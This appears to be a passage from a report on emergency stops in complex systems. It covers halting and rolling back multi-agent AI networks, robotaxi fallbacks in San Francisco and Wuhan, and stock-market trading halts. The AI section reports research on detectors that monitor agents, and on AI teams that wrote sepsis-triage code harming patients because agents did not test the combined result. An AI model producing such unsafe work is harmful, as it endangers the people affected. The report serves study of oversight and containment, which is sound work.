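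Some of these stops could be dangerous. Three of the six blocked agents watch for financial risk. One of them, which warns of breached limits, also receives data from a healthy agent that tracks the risk of the whole portfolio. The firm would lose those warnings during an emergency, while its credit-decision agent and most of its other agents kept running. A better brake would cut the link to the bad data and let the warning agent continue with the good data, perhaps with a notice that its data was incomplete.

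### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. If an agent booking a trip is stopped after it has paid for the flight but before it has reserved a hotel, someone must either finish the booking or cancel the flight. If the agent is stopped between sending the payment and receiving the confirmation, its records won't show whether the payment went through, and it might pay twice when restarted.

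In *SAFEFLOW*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) borrow a solution from databases. Their system logs each action with a unique number, the time, the sender, the recipient and whether the action is complete. After a stop, the log shows which actions were under way. If the airline or bank also checks the action numbers, it can refuse a duplicate payment.

The system also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system traces the steps that used its result and alerts the agents running them, which either roll back to an earlier state or make a new plan. Unrelated work can continue. This is more precise than blocking every downstream agent, because an agent may have used the bad result in only one of its twenty tasks.

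Rollback works well for a draft document or a test database. It can't unsend an email, and reversing a completed trade means making another trade, possibly at a worse price. When Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent's tools, they treat actions the agent can't reverse, such as trades, credit decisions and bank transfers, as twice as serious as reversible changes. It would be sensible to queue irreversible actions briefly so that a brake could still cancel them. A 60-second delay would matter little for most bank transfers but might be unacceptable for trading.

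The agents' shared files and memories also need cleaning up. In AI Village, stopping all four agents would have left the empty contact file in place, and the agents might well have resumed the search when restarted. The later a brake triggers, the more there is to clean up. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, a correction at the second message step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at the sixth step.

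Li and colleagues tested their system in 25 scenarios in which two to five agents competed for shared resources. GPT-4.1 completed all 25 scenarios with the system and one without it. This mainly shows that agents coordinate better when the system controls which of them may use a resource and when. The tests didn't measure how much damage a rollback would repair after an emergency stop.

### Why review by other agents often fails

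If agents could reliably catch one another's mistakes, a network might need its brake less often. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the team could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and money.

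Teams often made worse choices than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. For two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these measures reliably closed the gap.

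Teams seem to have done worse mainly because each agent kept to its own part. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

It helped more when the manager appointed a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. This worked for three of the five models in the sepsis task but was uneven for the other two. The most reliable measure combined the safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager gave to the whole team, although even this only partly closed the gap for one model in the news task.

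These experiments tested ways to organise a team and did not involve a brake, but they suggest where a brake's detector should go. A detector that checks each agent's output separately could pass all eight parts of a dangerous program. At least one detector has to test the combined result, and it needs permission to stop other agents' work.

### How often the detectors are wrong

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, come closest to measuring false and missed trips in the same test. They trained a small model to read the work of a group of agents after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The model should raise the alarm at the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have saved the task. It raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of sound runs and identified the step with the decisive error in 59.5 per cent of failing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro,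 a general-purpose model, identified that step in 54.0 per cent of failing runs but raised false alarms in 43.2 per cent of sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues' detector has a missed-trip rate of at most 40.5 per cent. The rate is probably lower, because an alarm that named the wrong step would still have stopped the run.

The difference in false alarms matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 contain a decisive error. The specialised detector would raise about 30 correctly placed alarms and 23 false ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise 27 correctly placed alarms and about 410 false ones, and staff would soon start ignoring its alarms.

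Even the specialised detector might raise more false alarms in practice than it did in the test. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or wandered off course, and they discarded planted errors that the agents had recovered from. Real networks produce many messy runs that still succeed. The test also used recorded runs, so it did not show what happens after an agent is stopped.

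A small mistake in setting the threshold can be just as damaging. Narayanan and Nagaraj's detector compares the average of an agent's last 100 pieces of reasoning with the average of 500 approved ones. Splitting the 500 in half and measuring how much the halves differ sets the threshold too low, because an average of 100 is noisier than an average of 250. Real comparisons vary about one and a half times as much as the halves do. A threshold set this way was meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy high-risk agents, but it flagged about 90 per cent of them. After Narayanan and Nagaraj matched the sample sizes, the detector made no errors on the 17 agents. But the data were synthetic and the planted changes were large, so this is weak evidence that the detector would catch subtle changes in a real model.

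False trips do less harm if the brake only pauses the agents for a check. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. When the system detects a possible early error, it halts the agents and searches again with a different query, which adds about 320 milliseconds. A routine check between stages adds 38 milliseconds. Because these delays are so short, a firm could tolerate many false trips.

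Xie and colleagues provide better evidence about stopping a cascade, because they tested a brake in working agent frameworks. The brake intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It lets through claims that the record supports and returns contradictory ones to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it either investigates uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning. If the sender keeps resubmitting a rejected claim, the brake drops it after a fixed number of attempts, which prevents an endless loop.

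The brake kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. This figure doesn't measure how many correct messages the brake delayed or rejected. The confirmed record is also a single point of failure, because a false claim in it would make the brake reject true claims that contradicted it.

This test and the fault-injection tests of quality-measuring breakers described in the first section are the strongest evidence that a brake can contain errors among AI components. All of these tests used deliberate faults, and none involved a network of thousands of agents belonging to different firms, which is what the tiered breaker is meant for.

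### What a firm can do now

A firm can limit cascading failures without a perfect detector. Reid and colleagues first suggest asking whether the task needs autonomous agents, because a fixed sequence of steps is often enough and gives errors fewer ways to spread. If it does need agents, they should pass information in forms with set fields instead of free text. In one of their examples, a contractor on a short-term job asks the company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot sends the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, a blank departure airport would act as a small automatic brake by making the booking agent stop and ask. If the brake triggers unnecessarily, the only result is one extra question.

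Reid and colleagues also want each running agent to have its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. Two copies of the same agent need separate identities, or a stop order meant for one may halt both. The firm should log what each agent received, did and passed on, and save checkpoints during long tasks so that it can return to a state from before an error. Practising restoring checkpoints on harmless tasks makes sense, since an untested checkpoint may turn out to be useless.

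These measures are much easier when one firm controls every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may wrongly think it does, for example because a customer has started using an agent to talk to the firm's chatbot. The firm can't shut down the customer's agent or roll back its work, but it can limit how many outside requests it accepts, check them before its own agents act on them, and close the connection in an emergency. Anything more requires an agreement with the other side about who may stop what, which should be made before the agents start working together.

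## Driverless cars that stop when unsure

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, still rely on stopping as their main emergency brake. This usually works well for one car on a quiet street. But while a booking agent can stop to ask which airport to use without making anyone else wait, a driverless car that stops to ask a question may be in the middle of a junction. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many cars belonging to one company stopped at about the same time and blocked the streets.

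### The minimal risk condition

Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car applies the brakes and leaves the rest to the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software must also find somewhere to leave the car. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), draft testing rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The response that gets the car there is called the fallback. A system failure can trigger it, and so can leaving the conditions the car was designed for, such as a certain area or type of weather. The car may stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb.

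The definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so a car that has stopped safely but is blocking the exit of a fire station would seem to satisfy it. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May 2026 change to draft United Nations rules that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase is more accurate because stopping reduces some risks but can increase others.

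Robotaxis can also take the milder step of waiting and asking a person. The California draft distinguishes between a remote driver, who steers and brakes the car, and a remote assistant, who only gives it information, advice or a new goal. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistants when its software is unsure whether to proceed. This arrangement fails closed, because the car stays where it is until an assistant answers.

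### The Cruise collision of 2023

Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in the road, because the car has to move again after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

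The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a minor side impact. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software didn't keep track of her.

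The first stop was the right action, but the second part of the fallback undid it. The software had to choose between staying put and pulling over just after a collision, when its picture of the surroundings was least reliable. The trip rule from the first section favours staying put, because a needless wait in the lane causes some traffic delay, while moving could kill a person under the car. Even a small chance that someone is there should therefore keep the car still.

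However, Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic in the months before August 2023. Making cars pull over more readily in response to such complaints increases the risk that they will move when they should stay still.

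California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. The company had also failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### The San Francisco power cut

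On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delayed replies added to the congestion.

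The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked for details. Waymo (2026) answered that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. The stops therefore totaled at least 53 hours.

The city's own account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. Together the two filings give this sequence:

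| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

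Most surprisingly, the last two rows show that the worst two hours came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The cars were still on the streets, and those heading to a depot or parking place may have had to cross dark junctions. Waymo sensibly brought the cars back in waves, since sending them all at once could have created another jam.

Waymo stresses that over 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is good evidence that most of the cars still worked, but much weaker evidence that the stops did little harm, because a car that drives on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drives on after three. The city couldn't check how long the stops lasted or where they happened, because Waymo had claimed that information was confidential. SFMTA estimates that as many as 64 stops ended only when someone came to move the car.

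Waymo's total also overstates the problem in one respect, because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic and other people's erratic driving. The city identified only 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. But SFMTA considers its own count far too low, because staff were busy with the emergency, and admits that it can't neatly separate the cars' effects from the power cut's.

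### How the queue grew

A simple model shows how a manageable number of questions can become a large queue. Suppose *N* cars are in the area, each drives for *T* minutes on average between requests, and the remote staff can answer *m* requests a minute. If *Q* cars are waiting, the others send (*N* − *Q*)/*T* requests a minute. Once the staff can't keep up, the queue grows until so few cars are moving that requests arrive only as fast as the staff answer them. That happens when:

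*Q* = *N* − *mT*

The product *mT* is the number of cars the staff can keep moving. If they answer 40 requests a minute and each car needs help every 16 minutes, *mT* is 640. The table shows what happens to fleets of different sizes, ignoring random variation:

| Cars in the area | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Almost none | Very short |
| 800 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 1,600 | 960 | 24 minutes |

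These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 makes six times as many cars wait if the number of staff stays the same. A company that added staff in proportion to its cars would keep the wait at four minutes, but it would still have too few people for any emergency that made the cars request help more often.

The model leaves out the streets, which probably make things worse. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, observes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If three cars are stopped in a line, answering the rear car first doesn't get it moving. Remote staff can't easily choose the right order if they treat each car as a separate problem. The blocking also made the event partly a cascade, because the power cut stopped many cars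 separately and each stopped car could then stop others.

City dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews between about 3 and 8 p.m., and SFMTA reports that one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and the hotline. The same overload had therefore delayed both the normal way of releasing a car and the backup, which is a common-mode failure.

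That failure looks avoidable. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, which a few people with no other duties could handle. Other callers may have used the line too, but it's hard to believe that a properly separate hotline would have needed 53 minutes. The city also had an earlier warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

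### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need less confirmation at dark traffic lights. In the model, doubling the time between each car's requests to 32 minutes would raise *mT* to 1,280 and eliminate the queue for a fleet of 800. A fleet of 1,600 would still have 320 cars waiting.

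The trip rule supports this change. A single dark light might mean that the software has misread the junction, but dark lights are expected during a known blackout, so the probability of danger is lower. A needless stop also does more harm when hundreds of other cars are stopping. For both reasons, a car can proceed with less confirmation than usual that it is safe. The drawback is that one wrong setting could now make cars across a whole fleet proceed when they should stop. The cars must also still stop for dangers unrelated to the lights.

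Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights, so it now monitors the whole fleet as well as each car. The alert should help Waymo suspend service sooner than the 55 minutes it took after the surge, but people still have to act on it.

These fixes address the last emergency fairly well, but they did not prevent a different one on the Fourth of July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. Knowing that the traffic lights were out would not have helped these cars. A waiting car uses power, so one that pauses for too long can run out of battery, and then nobody can release it remotely.

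### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). That is at least a tenth of the Wuhan fleet, which CarExpert puts at around 1,000.

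Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors opened, but GDN Online notes that some people hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. The minimal risk condition left them to choose between staying in a stopped car on a busy road and walking along it. Police reported no injuries, but CarExpert cites a report linking at least three road accidents to the disruption.

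Baidu had not explained the cause by late April. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in the cars' software or their connection to central computers had triggered each car's "safe stop". This is plausible but unconfirmed. If they're right, this was a common-mode failure and needs a different remedy from San Francisco's. More remote staff can clear a queue of questions, but they can't help cars that have lost their connection. Those cars would need enough independent equipment on board to leave the overpass and stop somewhere safer.

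After the outage, authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, and China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the permit freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. If the report is accurate, a fault at one company stopped its competitors from adding cars or expanding to new cities.

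### Why testing one car isn't enough

Suppose each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment. If the cars fail independently, a fleet of 800 will have fewer than one stuck car on average, and the chance of 100 being stuck at once is negligible. A company could measure each car's chance accurately by driving one car for years and still learn nothing about whether 100 cars will fail together. That depends on what the cars share, such as software, a network, remote staff and the city's traffic lights.

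Uneventful test miles are useful evidence about how a car drives, but they show little about how a company copes when hundreds of its cars need help. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announces rules adopted on 28 April, describes a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. The 829 cars in the blackout could have met that minimum by driving about 60 miles each.

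California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also requires a safety case that covers "operational safety". A company could use that part to show that its remote staff can handle a surge. Applicants must also report cars immobilised during the previous 12 months. The form, California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025), has a code for several cars from one manufacturer that block a lane at the same time within 50 metres of one another. The code would identify a cluster at one junction but not 100 cars stuck at 100 different junctions. A regulator who looked for the second pattern could still find it from the times and coordinates on the form.

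The April rules do more about emergencies. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, which is the most direct control on *N* in the model.

The 30-second rule addresses the hotline failure well if it holds on the worst days as well as the average ones. The two-minute rule is less certain to work. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on the day of the blackout, the city messaged driverless-car companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car still blocked the street, and a dispatcher was on hold with the company at 5:53. Sending an order quickly doesn't help if the car can't carry it out, so a better measure would be the time until the last car has left.

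San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, with discussion-based exercises and, on request, drills on real roads. Waymo argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules, since most cars had handled it and the company had already made improvements. After July, the city has the better argument. Waymo can fix each problem after it happens, but a city that expects a major earthquake has good reason to want tests beforehand. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also wants remote assistance to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

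Mayor Daniel Lurie has since requested statewide robotaxi standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

A company could test its fleet without stranding real cars by simulating all of them on a map of the city, turning off a third of the traffic lights, and counting the cars still waiting after an hour. It could then repeat the test with twice as many cars, half the staff or no network. To get realistic answering times for the simulation, the company should also run a drill in which its real remote staff receive the recorded requests from 20 December, first at the original rate and then at double. During the drill, city dispatchers could call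 the hotline without warning and time how long it takes someone to answer.

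## Trading halts in stock and cryptocurrency markets

Trading halts avoid the main problem with stopping robotaxis, which is that the stopped cars block the road. But traders can anticipate a halt, and because it locks them into whatever they own, those who expect one may rush to sell or refuse to buy. Halts also affect one another, so a pause that does little harm in one stock can cause trouble when hundreds of securities pause on the same morning. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988 and single-stock halts in 2010. The exchanges log every order, so the evidence about these halts is unusually good.

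### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* traces the fall to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The firm's program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

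High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and tried to sell them on. Few other buyers remained, so they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. All this trading raised the volume, and the firm's program responded by selling faster. The program used volume as a measure of demand, but volume was a very poor measure that afternoon. If traders triple the volume by passing the same contracts around, a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume triples its sales, although no new buyers have arrived.

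At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades paused the contract for five seconds. The software, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when a run of stop orders would move the price too far. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally that followed. In a separate account, CME Group gives the offered price at reopening as 1,056.75. Three minutes later the contract had reached 1,097, almost 4 per cent higher.

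The sequence fits CME's explanation but doesn't prove it. Stop Logic trips only after a very fast fall, and a price that has fallen too far in a few seconds will often bounce back anyway. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need a similar crash without a pause. Still, the pause probably helped, given the timing. The price had been falling for more than four minutes, stopped falling at the pause, and then rose even though the firm's program kept selling until about 2:51. Buyers had evidently come back in strength, which is what the pause was meant to achieve.

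Stop Logic did not rescue the stock market, however, and some shares were still collapsing after the futures had begun to recover. It covered the futures, while the shares kept trading on other exchanges, where many automated firms had switched off their own systems because the prices looked wrong. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody had expected to use. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports that between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close.

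FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke. A computer can easily submit a new order in that time, but a person would struggle to find out why the price has moved.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

From June 2010, the exchanges paused trading in any covered stock whose price moved too far within five minutes. This rule acted only after a bad trade had happened, and a single mistaken trade could trigger it. In April 2013, the exchanges began replacing it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks bad trades before any decision to halt trading.

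The rule sets a price band around a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan, the website of the exchanges' joint scheme, the band is now 5 per cent either way for a large company's stock priced above $3, and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. If a large company's stock has a reference price of $25, nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If heavy selling brings the lowest price at which anyone offers the stock down to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Normal trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take every offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause for all markets, which it can extend by another five.

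Waiting to see whether a signal persists usually lets the damage grow, but the band stops the price from falling further during the 15 seconds, so this wait does little harm. It also avoids many needless pauses. The SEC's order approving the permanent rule, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), cites analyses in which over 90 per cent of limit states ended within five seconds.

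Because the reference price moves, the brake responds to how fast a price changes and can miss a slow collapse. A stock that lost 4 per cent every five minutes would stay inside its band and be 39 per cent cheaper after an hour. Letting it keep trading may well be right, since an hour gives people time to look for the reason and decide what the company is worth. The rule also doesn't stop a firm with faulty software if its orders stay inside the bands. After Knight Capital's runaway orders cost it more than $400 million in 2012, attention turned to kill functions inside trading firms.

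The exchanges tested the brake in stages, first on large stocks outside the opening and closing minutes, then on nearly everything. In the early results, Moise and Flaherty, economists at the SEC, found fewer pauses in large stocks than under the 2010 rule but more in small ones, and no overall drop in cancelled trades, which they used to measure obvious errors. They also found that prices tended to return to the old band after a pause. Those stocks had probably run short of buyers for a moment, which is the problem the pause is supposed to solve, so these pauses were probably not all false alarms. The SEC suspects that faulty reference prices at the start of the day produced some of the extra pauses, and later data support this.

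### The morning of 24 August 2015

Trading pauses were introduced gradually and were first tested by a market-wide fall on Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy losses abroad. There were 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to the New York Stock Exchange's review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,061 of them.

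Most of these products are exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, they often didn't know what the basket was worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:40, ten minutes into trading, it had opened only 54 per cent of them. Others had opened and then paused. If a fund held a hundred stocks and several had no current price, traders could only roughly estimate the fund's value, so they offered less for it or stopped trading. The fund's price then fell further, which triggered a halt in the fund itself and left anyone using it to offset another risk without a current price for it.

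The halts were only part of the cause. QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq stocks, also fell far below the value of its basket, although all of those stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the quarter of funds with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was five for the loss of standing orders to buy and sell, and 21 for the strongest predictor, how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. Investors who wanted to get out of American shares quickly had sold the funds that represented them. According to the SEC figure reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 80 per cent of funds did not pause.

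Other brakes had helped to remove the buyers. Trading firms' computers have fail-safes that stop trading when prices look impossible, on the reasonable assumption that a faulty data feed is more likely than a real price that strange. On 24 August the strange prices were real, and Wilson and colleagues think that they tripped many of these fail-safes. Firms also had to stop when they reached their own risk limits, until a person overrode the limits. Each firm was protecting itself sensibly, but a market needs buyers, and the brakes all responded to the same signal by removing them.

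The exchanges' power to cancel trades made buying even riskier. Wilson and colleagues describe a trader who buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange later cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand, the trader owes 100 shares. If the fund's price has returned to $103 by then, buying those shares turns the $10 profit into a $690 loss. Traders at 9:35 couldn't have known that the exchanges would cancel very few trades that day.

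The brake then obstructed the recovery. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes, so a large fund could fall 10 per cent before 9:45 without a pause, but only rise 5 per cent afterwards. A fund that had dropped from $100 to $90 and began to rebound quickly would hit its ceiling at $94.50. If it reopened there, it could hit another at about $99.20. One trader quoted by Wilson and colleagues called this "elevator down" and "stairs up". Over 60 per cent of the pauses on that day of panic selling stopped a rising price, and 88 per cent of those came after the bands narrowed, so more than half of all the day's pauses interrupted a recovery after 9:45.

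Trading in 79 funds paused at least five times each, for a total of 552 pauses, or about seven per fund. At five minutes a pause, nobody could trade the average fund in this group for about 35 minutes.

The market-wide brake, by contrast, didn't trip. Its sensor is the S&P 500 index, and a 7 per cent fall stops all share trading for 15 minutes. According to the SEC's research note, reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index's publisher used only prices from each stock's main exchange. For stocks that had not yet opened in New York, it used Friday's closing price. The published index therefore fell by only 5.2 per cent, while the same 500 shares had fallen by 8 per cent at current trading prices. Not tripping was correct under the rule, which refers to the published index, but the brake probably would have tripped if the index had used current prices. It may have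 been lucky that it didn't, because the largest S&P 500 fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, and a 15-minute halt could easily have delayed the rebound.

### What the exchanges changed

Most of the repairs changed how trading starts, because the brake had done the most harm there. If a stock has no opening trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close. The old method used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which can be absurd when hardly anyone is trading the security. Based on their analysis, the exchanges predicted that this change alone would remove 80 to 90 per cent of spurious pauses, and the number did drop significantly.

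Since November 2017, no exchange has been allowed to resume trading a paused stock until its main exchange holds an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders. If the orders don't balance, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range of prices it will accept. Extending the pause until the orders balance is better than a fixed five-minute pause, after which trading restarts whether or not enough buyers have come back. The process is similar to a controlled restart after a complete shutdown.

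Exchanges could also restart trading in a stock milliseconds before the central system sent out new price bands. On 24 August, this allowed 4,059 trades outside the bands in 453 securities. The New York exchange group's all-electronic market, which lists most of the funds, now waits for the new bands before restarting trading.

The SEC's 2019 order also ended the double-width bands at the opening and made the rule permanent, six years after the pilot began. Based on past data, the narrower bands would raise the number of stocks hitting a limit in the first 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, though the exchanges expected fewer in practice because traders would adjust their orders to the new limits. The SEC accepted the risk of more pauses in return for fewer trades at extreme prices, and required regular public reports on how the bands perform. Those reports may matter more than any particular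 width, because the exchanges had already amended the rule seventeen times and had discovered its worst faults only when it failed.

### China's four-day breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

The circuit breaker tripped on the first day of trading, Monday 4 January. The index had fallen 5 per cent shortly after 1 p.m., which paused trading, and it took about six minutes after the pause for the fall to reach 7 per cent. On Thursday the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, triggering another pause. When trading resumed, it fell the remaining 2 points in about two minutes, and the market closed after roughly 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

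The Chinese thresholds were too close together. After a fall of 5 per cent, trading paused for 15 minutes, and anyone still wanting to sell knew that a further fall of 2 per cent would stop them selling until the next day. American thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and only the last closes the market for the day, according to the exchanges' rule filing with the SEC and their current rulebooks. The first Chinese threshold was also low for a market whose index had fallen more than 5 per cent on several days in 2015.

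*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts on those two days failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment, and added to volatility and speculation. The breaker probably made those two days worse, but it didn't cause all of the selling. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the expiry that week of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares kept falling after regulators suspended the breaker and lost about a fifth of their value in January, so other factors probably drove the month's decline.

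### Why a halt can attract the price

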